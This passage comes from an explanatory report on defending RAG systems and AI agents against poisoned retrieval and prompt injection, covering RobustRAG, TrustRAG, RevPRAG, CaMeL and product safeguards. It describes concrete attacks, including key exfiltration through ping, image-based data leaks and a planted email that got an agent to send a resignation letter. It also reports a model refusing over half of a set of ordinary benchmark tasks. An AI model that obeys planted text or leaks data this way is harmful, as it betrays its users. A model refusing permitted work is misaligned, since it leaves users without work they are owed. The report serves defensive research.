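- For longer texts, it combines the model's predictions for each next word, so that no single passage can have more than a limited influence on any word.

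The vote shows most clearly how the guarantee works. Suppose the attacker can plant up to *k′* passages. Count the votes from the honest passages that remain, and let *v*<sub>1</sub> be the votes for the leading answer and *v*<sub>2</sub> the votes for the runner-up. The leading answer is certain to win if

$$v_1-v_2>k'$$

The attacker can do best by giving all *k′* votes to the runner-up, but under the condition these are too few for the runner-up to win. This holds however persuasive the planted passages are and however much the attacker knows about the system.

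#### A vote over ten passages

In the earlier example, an employee asks how long they have to submit a travel expense claim. Suppose the search returns ten genuine passages. Six give the correct deadline of 30 days. The passages ranked third and sixth come from an old handbook that says 60 days, and those ranked eighth and tenth don't mention a deadline. Each planted passage pushes the lowest-ranked genuine passage out of the ten.

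| Planted passages | Honest votes for 30 days | Honest votes for 60 days | Worst possible result | Is 30 days certain to win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 6 to 3 | Yes |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 to 4 | Yes |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 5 to 5 | No |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 to 6 | No |

Three planted passages out of the ten are enough to break the guarantee, because they can repeat a wrong answer already in an honest passage. An attacker who wants the answer to be 90 days, which no honest passage supports, would need five planted passages to win outright.

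#### How much the guarantee covers

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on ten passages from Google searches, one of which the attacker could control. With two small models, the vote guaranteed a correct answer to 69% and 71% of multiple-choice questions. The keyword and next-word methods guaranteed a correct answer to only 26% to 38% of short-answer questions, since combining free text is harder than counting votes. The system may still answer the remaining questions correctly under attack, but without a guarantee. Actual attacks on the short-answer questions succeeded no more than 15% of the time, compared with 37% to 97% without the defence.

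To calculate the guarantee for a test question, the researchers had to know the correct answer and which passages were poisoned. A company can use the guarantee to judge how well a system would resist poisoned passages on similar questions, but a user can't use it to check a particular reply.

The guaranteed accuracy falls to zero when five of the ten passages are planted. Xiang and colleagues argue that no method can do better from the passages alone, because even a person couldn't tell which half to believe. They also tested the method mainly on questions that a single passage can answer. A model that reads passages separately can't work out where a company's founder was born if one passage names the founder and another gives that person's birthplace. Reading passages in groups of three helped keep ordinary accuracy high but weakened the guarantee, since one planted passage can then spoil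 a whole group.

Reports differ on how much RobustRAG affects speed and accuracy. In the original tests, it took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG, and its accuracy without an attack was usually about the same. Zhou and colleagues, comparing it with their own method, found that it took 11 to 12 times as long and reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on Natural Questions from 76% to 45% when there was no attack. Different software may explain the gap in speed, but the loss of accuracy suggests that the default settings don't suit every model.

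#### Adding search rank to the vote

ReliabilityRAG also queries the model with each document separately. A second model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the system keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another. If two sets are equally large, it keeps the one with higher-ranked documents. In Shen and colleagues' five-document example, documents 1, 2 and 3 agree, as do documents 1, 2 and 5, so the system keeps 1, 2 and 3.

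If the contradiction checker never makes a mistake, this method keeps exactly the honest documents as long as fewer than half are planted. With an imperfect checker, the proof holds only if at most a fifth are planted, there are many documents, and error rates are low. With eight honest documents, the checker must wrongly report a contradiction between two honest answers less than about 6% of the time. The checker in the paper classified 91% of pairs correctly in a standard test and 70% in a deliberately difficult one. These scores measure something slightly different from the error rates in the proof, but they leave real doubt about whether the guarantee would apply to an ordinary search.

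### Removing passages that are too similar

A vote fails once an attacker controls most of the passages. TrustRAG tries to remove planted passages before that happens. It looks for passages with very similar embeddings, which tend to result when an attacker generates several texts to support one false answer.

In the first stage, TrustRAG sorts the retrieved passages into two groups by their embeddings and removes a group if its members are suspiciously alike. It also compares the passages' wording, so that it doesn't discard a legitimate passage that was grouped with one planted text. In the second stage, the model writes what it can about the question without using the passages, then compares this text with the passages that remain. It discards passages that conflict or seem irrelevant, then selects either its own text or the passages as the basis for its answer.

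The table shows how often PoisonedRAG succeeded on Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 8B, according to Zhou and colleagues.

| Share of passages planted | No defence | RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73% | 27% | 9% |
| 40% | 93% | 46% | 1% |
| 60% | 97% | 63% | 1% |
| 80% | 98% | 75% | 1% |
| 100% | 98% | 83% | 2% |

RobustRAG starts to fail well before the planted passages are a majority, probably because many legitimate passages don't contain the answer and so don't count against the planted ones. TrustRAG does worst with the fewest planted passages, because a single planted text has no others to be grouped with and is harder to detect. Its first stage alone missed half of those attacks, but the second stage caught most of them.

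In the last row, every passage was planted, but TrustRAG still answered 83% of the questions correctly, so the answers must have come from the model's own knowledge. That is possible for public facts the model learned in training, but it would not work for a company's expense policy.

Jung and colleagues tested this weakness with NeoQA, a set of questions about fictional events, so a model can answer them only from the documents. With no attack, TrustRAG removed 91% of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29% to 6%. Changing the similarity threshold didn't solve the problem. TrustRAG is therefore least suitable for private and recent information, which is what people usually build RAG systems to provide.

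A later method, *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026), avoids relying on the model's knowledge. It retrieves ten passages instead of five, deletes near-duplicates and looks for tight groups among the rest. It then removes the most suspicious group, but only if that group has at least three members. With five planted passages per question, attacks succeeded 1% to 16% of the time on average, depending on the attack and the question set. The method wrongly removed at most 10% of the clean passages.

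The minimum of three protects legitimate passages, but if an attacker plants only one or two, GuardRAG may find no group to remove and pass everything to the model. CorruptRAG can exploit this because it needs only one text per question.

### RevPRAG and the model's internal activity

*RevPRAG* examines the model's activations before it answers, rather than the retrieved passages. Activations are the numbers each layer of a language model produces as it processes text. Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024) recorded the activations for the last word fragment of the input at every layer, both for correct answers based on accurate passages and for false answers based on planted ones. They then trained a small network to tell the two patterns apart. To check a new answer, RevPRAG compares its activations with a set of labelled examples and gives it the label of the closest match.

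Across five models and three question sets, RevPRAG caught 97% to 99.9% of the poisoned answers and wrongly flagged 0.1% to 7% of the correct ones. It did almost as well when only one of the five passages was planted, a case where group-based methods struggle. In a comparison on Llama 3 8B, a detector that checks how the model reacts when words are masked caught 89% to 99% of poisoned cases, but its false-positive rate reached 37%, while RevPRAG's stayed below 2%.

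Someone using a model through a company's online service can't normally see its activations, so only the company or the user of an open model could run RevPRAG. The tests used old and small models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. The training examples included no honest mistakes, so it's unclear how RevPRAG would label an answer based on an outdated policy. Even when RevPRAG is right, it only gives a warning, and the user still needs to get a correct answer from somewhere else.

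### When agreement between sources proves little

Comparing passages helps only if the honest ones contain enough information to answer the question. If the attacker wrote the only relevant page, there is nothing to compare it with. Comparison can also reject correct new information. When a company changes its expense deadline, the new policy may be the only correct document in a store full of old ones, and a vote among the passages would go against it.

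The Pravda network publishes the same false stories on many websites, and a system that counts passages could treat each copy as independent evidence. GuardRAG deletes passages whose embeddings are at least 98% similar, but a reworded copy may fall below that threshold. Attackers have good reason to reword their copies, since several different-looking sources swayed Gemini 3 Flash more often than one did.

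Making filters more sensitive to agreement between passages would harm honest sources. In the TRACE study, 17 questions had at least three clean passages supporting the correct answer. TRACE raised an alert in 39% of the tests on these questions, compared with 13% on ordinary clean searches. The sample is small, but the result makes sense because TRACE can detect when several passages support the same answer but cannot determine whether they do so honestly.

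Counting independent origins would be better than counting passages. Ten websites that repeat one press release should count as one vote, while a court record and an account by a reporter who attended the trial should count as two. Provenance records would help, but they can't reveal that one person secretly runs three sites that look unrelated.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

Some poisoned documents will get past all these defences. If a user reports a wrong answer, the company can try to find the document that caused it. RAGForensics, a system by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, retrieves the top passages for the user's question again and asks a language model whether each one encourages the wrong answer. It removes those that do and repeats the search until all the retrieved passages are clean.

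The judging model must assess only whether the passage leads to the answer, not whether the answer is true. This is easier than spotting a falsehood because the user has already supplied the suspect answer. In tests with 50 reported errors for each attack and question set, RAGForensics classified 97% to 99.6% of texts correctly. It also did well against planted texts that misdescribed their purpose or included the correct answer as a disguise.

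RAGForensics tests whether a wrong answer came from poisoned documents by removing the suspect texts and running the question again. If the answer stays the same, the error probably came from the model's training. But the method has no built-in way to check the user's complaint, and the judging model doesn't consider whether the answer is true. Someone who falsely reports a correct answer could therefore get legitimate documents removed, so a person should review the complaint before deleting anything.

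The method also can't trace attacks that produce random errors instead of one chosen answer, and it removes whole texts, which is wasteful if an attacker has changed only one sentence in a useful manual. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) describes a system that tries to find the exact characters responsible, so that an administrator can remove the planted sentence and keep the rest.

Tracing protects the next person who asks, but only after someone notices a wrong answer. An employee who trusts a false 90-day deadline may not learn that it is wrong until the company rejects the claim.

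## Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Some poisoned content will get past every filter, so designers also have to plan for an agent that has already relied on it or followed its instructions. The damage then depends on what the agent can access and do.

### What an attacker needs besides a deceived model

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three things that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. If any one of them is missing, the theft fails. An agent that reads strangers' web pages but can't open its user's files has no private data to leak. An agent that can open the files but reads nothing written by strangers won't encounter the attacker's instructions. If it can do both but can't communicate with the outside world, it can't send the data to the attacker.

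Other kinds of harm need a slightly different combination. In Zscaler's test, the models that paid for the fake licence key needed only an untrusted page and a payment tool, not private data. An agent can obey a command to delete files even if it has no way to send anything out.

Companies have mostly worked on the third element. Willison lists more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Google's NotebookLM, in which researchers demonstrated this kind of theft. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route the data took. But there are many routes. An agent can leak data by loading an image or offering the user a link, because the web address can contain the stolen data.

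*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes two ways to steal data that developers overlooked. In ChatGPT's Mac app, planted text that reached the assistant's memory made it load an invisible image whose address contained what the user had typed. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could contact unknown sites, but not before running ping, which checks whether another computer responds, so a planted instruction could make it send out secret keys through ping.

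Users can also create the dangerous combination themselves by connecting several MCP servers that are each safe alone. Willison warns that no vendor can protect them from this. David C recommends that a model have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing, a rule that came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then lose access to any tool its user wouldn't let the stranger use.

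Removing access does little against planted falsehoods. A false claim needs only an agent that repeats it and a user who believes the answer.

### Teaching models whose instructions to follow

A less drastic approach leaves the agent's powers unchanged and tries to make the model obey only its developer and user. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes several versions. Developers can train the model to prioritise the developer's and user's instructions over anything in a fetched page. They can also mark or encode fetched text so that the model can more easily recognise its origin, which is called spotlighting, or repeat the user's task after the fetched text. These methods are easy to add to an existing agent, but they can't guarantee protection because they rely on the model's learned behaviour.

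Test results vary with the model and the tasks. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist planted instructions. Attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo, a common benchmark of simulated office, banking, chat and travel tasks, and 9.0% on a new benchmark with less predictable tasks. *AgentSys* (2026) reports that spotlighting barely reduced attacks on GPT-4o-mini, though that is an old and small model. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in the test by Peters-Gill and colleagues without any added defence. They warn that this does not show immunity, because the attacks were fixed, and adaptive attackers in a large competition had succeeded against every leading model tested.

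Willison (2025) argues that a defence that works 99% of the time isn't good enough, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%, and wants a fix as reliable as the one for SQL injection. The argument is strongest for agents that hold something valuable and face attackers who can keep trying. For an agent that mostly encounters crude planted text, stopping 99% of it would still prevent a lot of harm.

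### CaMeL and the fixed plan

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, is the best-known design that doesn't rely on the model's judgment. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models. A planner decides which tools to use based on the user's request, without seeing any fetched text, while a quarantined model with no tools reads that text.

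Even with the work divided this way, a poisoned document can make the quarantined model return the attacker's email address when the planner requests someone else's. CaMeL addresses this by labelling every piece of data with its source and who may read it. Ordinary software, the interpreter, runs the plan and checks the labels against a set of rules before each tool call.

#### A meeting reminder, step by step

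*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the system with a harmless task in which a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

| Step | What happens | Status of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The planner reads the request and writes a short program containing the next three steps | Trusted |
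| Fetch | The interpreter retrieves the latest email | Untrusted |
| Extract | The quarantined model finds Bob's address in the email | Untrusted, because it came from the email |
| Send | The interpreter checks the address, then sends the reminder or asks the user first | Depends on the rule for sending email |

Suppose the email also contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The instruction might deceive the quarantined model, but that model can't send anything, and its answer has to be an email address. The planner never receives the instruction, and its plan has no step for forwarding the inbox, so the interpreter won't forward it.

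If the email gives a false address for Bob, the plan still runs as written, but the interpreter records that the address came from an untrusted email. Unless the user's rules already list the address as trusted, the interpreter prompts the user for approval before sending the reminder. If the user approves without checking the address, the reminder goes to a stranger.

Rules can be stricter for riskier tools. For example, *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule for payments that neither the recipient nor the amount may come from untrusted text. CaMeL checks such a rule only when the plan reaches the payment, so a long task may fail at the last step. CaMeLoT extends CaMeL by checking some kinds of rule against the whole plan before running any of it. If the plan breaks one of these rules, CaMeLoT sends it back to the planner for repair.

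#### Security results and the cost in completed tasks

Attacks on CaMeL rarely succeed. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that the original evaluation recorded two successful attacks, neither clearly a failure of the design. In one, the user asked the agent to carry out a document's instructions, which is outside CaMeL's stated scope. In the other, the agent only quoted hotel reviews, but the scoring software counted the quotation as following the attacker's instructions. *SecureClaw* (2026) later tested CaMeL on 629 AgentDojo attacks, and none succeeded.

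It is less clear how much CaMeL reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, put its completion rate in the original tests at 67%. It completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks in the *SecureClaw* test and 30% in the *AgentSys* test, where the same model without a defence completed 64%. Both lower figures come from researchers promoting rival systems, who had little reason to make CaMeL perform as well as it could.

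Peters-Gill and colleagues tested newer models. They adapted AgentDojo so that a coordinating agent passed parts of each task to specialist agents, and gave every agent its own CaMeL system. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, also worked on CaMeL, so any bias probably favors it.

| Model | Attacks succeeding without CaMeL | With CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
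| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 69.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 27.8% | 13.4% |

On average, CaMeL cut successful attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most protection but completed about half as many tasks. The drop was much smaller for the two strongest models, which suggests that better planners cope better with the restrictions. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks, perhaps because it recognised a security benchmark, so its figures understate its ability. On the other 45 tasks, CaMeL lowered its completion rate from 91.1% to 84.4%.

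All the attacks that still succeeded exploited the handover between agents. One agent copied text from a web page into its request to another agent, whose planner then treated the text as a user's instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by passing fetched data through a separate channel that the second planner can't read. No attacks succeeded after that, but GPT-5.5's completion rate fell further, to 66.0%.

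These tests used the fixed plan without any of CaMeL's rules about data, and adding them would probably make the agent fail more tasks. In reruns for *The LLMbda Calculus*, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model when the rules were off. With the rules on, every attack failed, but the agent completed far fewer tasks.

#### Why ordinary tasks fail

Most of the failures in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues happened because the planner has to commit to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can open a file, find that it needs a second one and fetch it, but a CaMeL agent can do this only if the plan already allowed for it. In some cases, an agent that was asked for data from one period returned data from another, and the plan continued anyway.

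*From Models to Services* (2026) points out that a fixed plan can't express a task whose steps must depend on untrusted data, such as when a coding agent searches for an error message, reads an answer and then decides what to try. When a user asked one planner in *The LLMbda Calculus* to follow a file's instructions, it got around this restriction by writing a plan with a ready-made response for every tool the file might mention. This gave control back to whoever wrote the file.

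Agents that operate a computer through its screen are another hard case, because they normally look at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner prepare for many possible screens in advance. Its plans averaged 213 lines of code and about 40 branches. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading the screen, their system solved 57% of the 109 tasks that the unprotected agent had solved within five attempts, and 28% on the first attempt. It used about 1.9 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent.

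#### What a fixed plan can't stop

If asked about flood barriers, a CaMeL agent could still repeat the invented test results from the earlier example, because doing so follows the plan and breaks no rule. The labels can show that the results came from an untrusted page, but the rest of the summary came from untrusted pages too.

A summary can also pass a planted instruction on to a person. Tallam and Miller describe a document with a line telling the reader to forward the file to an outside address. The agent can't forward the file, but it might repeat the line in its summary, and the user might then forward it. They suggest scanning the agent's answers for such text, which has the same weaknesses as other detectors.

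An attacker can also influence which of the planned steps the agent takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Many of their agent's plans included a step for closing cookie notices, so they put a fake notice inside an advertisement. The model reading the screen pointed to the fake button, and the agent's click led to the attacker's site. They tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking a second model to check the click, but neither check stopped every version of the attack.

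CaMeL also depends on the user's own request being safe. The "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found don't meet this condition, because they put a company's text into the request, so a planner would treat that text as coming from the user.

### Safeguards in current products

Commercial agents mostly rely on simpler limits. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) recommends keeping its browser agent logged out of accounts unless a task needs them, and then logging in only to specific sites. The agent asks for confirmation before certain important actions, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. OpenAI also advises against broad requests, such as to review all emails and do whatever is needed, because they make it easier for planted text to steer the agent.

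In an attack that OpenAI found in its own tests, a user asked an agent to write an out-of-office reply. While doing so, the agent read a planted email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. The user could have stopped the letter if a clear confirmation prompt had appeared first.

Restrictions on where an agent can send data work best when they block everything by default. Pogorelec (2026), in *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, reports this advice from Amazon's cloud business AWS, which sells such controls, and the training organisation SANS. Both regard written instructions to the model as suggestions. Developers still have to choose the exceptions carefully. Claude Code's list of commands that could run without approval mistakenly included ping, which was enough to let secret keys out. Blocking by default also works for links and images.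 If software lets an agent load only approved addresses, it doesn't have to recognise a stolen password inside an unfamiliar address. But an attacker may still be able to get data out through an approved site that lets anyone post or receive messages.

A spending limit caps the loss without requiring anyone to recognise the fraud. It works well against the $5,000 payment request that Unit 42 found but poorly against a $3 licence key. A limit on total spending would also stop a long series of small payments, but only after the first few had gone through.

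#### Approval fatigue

Confirmation prompts depend on a person reading them. People who see such prompts all day tend to approve them automatically, which security writers call approval fatigue. Willison notes that this can happen to experts too, citing the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. CaMeL has the same problem, since it asks the user whenever a rule can't settle the matter.

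Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, propose asking the user for approval less often. Their version of CaMeL would let the agent read public or internal information without asking. It would ask for a quick confirmation before changing the user's own files if untrusted data was involved, and for stronger proof of identity before sending emails, making payments or doing anything else that is hard to undo. The idea is sensible, but they didn't test it on CaMeL or measure whether fewer requests made users more attentive.

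Showing users fewer approval prompts won't help if the remaining ones omit the details users need to judge the action. In Invariant Labs' demonstration, Cursor's approval window hid the stolen key. In the test by Choi and colleagues, Claude in Chrome didn't identify the button it was about to click. In both cases, even an attentive user had too little information to see a reason to refuse.

### Whether design can contain the problem

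In the December 2025 post for the National Cyber Security Centre, David C doubts that developers will ever fully fix prompt injection and suggests treating it as a "confused deputy" problem. A confused deputy is a program with special privileges that someone without them tricks into acting on their behalf. Programmers can normally fix such a program, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because no such fix exists for them. David C advises that an organisation that can't tolerate the remaining risk may have chosen the wrong job for a language model.

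OpenAI wrote two weeks later that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams aimed at people. Its main response is to keep training its models against an automated attacker and to strengthen the surrounding safeguards.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, argues that training a model to resist attacks is not enough, because attackers have repeatedly beaten defences built into models, first in computer vision and now in language models. It proposes treating the model as untrusted, much as an operating system treats an ordinary program, and enforcing limits outside it. The paper examines eleven real attacks on agents and finds that all involved information flowing where it should not have. It argues that established security principles could have prevented them, although this is easier to say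 in hindsight.

These positions are closer than they sound. David C also wants ordinary software to enforce limits, and cites CaMeL as one of the first major publications on the subject. Debenedetti and colleagues themselves write that CaMeL does not fully solve prompt injection, partly because users have to write and maintain its rules. The positions differ on how much an agent can still do once its designers have made it safe.

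The systems paper describes this as unresolved. A phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. An agent's job changes with every request, so somebody has to turn each vague request into exact rules about what the agent may access. Agents also have good reasons to follow some instructions they find, such as a project's guide to building its code. Tests on newer models give some support to the optimists, since the strongest models lost fewer tasks under CaMeL. But those tests covered simulated offices and banks with few tools, which are much easier to plan for than the open web.

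### Official guidance and who bears the loss

David C's post gives advice on design and operation, organised around a European standard for AI security. Besides limiting what agents can do, it recommends keeping detailed logs. Attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, so a series of failed attempts to use a tool may be an early warning. David C also advises being suspicious of any product that promises to "stop" prompt injection, and warns that if developers ignore the problem, there could be a wave of breaches like the one that followed the spread of SQL databases.

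The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft guide, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, Vassilev and colleagues, 2026), on 9 November 2026. It sets out common terms for attacks on AI systems and describes ways to reduce and manage the harm. The draft is open for comment until 18 December and is meant to inform later standards.

A second American document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), covers what to do after something goes wrong. Its ten voluntary practices include monitoring for unexpected activity, keeping evidence, shutting down an agent that misbehaves and telling the people affected, and are mainly for organisations that train or test advanced agents. It defines an incident as covering only actions that neither the operator nor an "adversarial source" directed, which excludes cases where an agent followed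 a planted instruction. The practices would still be useful in such cases, but a company that applied the definition literally might not count them as incidents.

Neither David C nor OpenAI says who should pay when a deceived agent loses somebody's money or data, and voluntary practices can't settle the question. The owner bears the loss first. The attacker may be impossible to trace, so the owner might seek compensation from the agent's developer, the company that deployed it or the site that hosted the planted text.

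Confirmation prompts could complicate such a claim, because the developer can point out that the user approved the action. That defence is reasonable only if the prompt clearly showed the recipient and the amount. When an agent repeats a planted falsehood, there may be no prompt at all. Someone who buys the wrong flood barrier on an agent's advice has made the purchase personally, and would first have to show that the advice came from a poisoned page.
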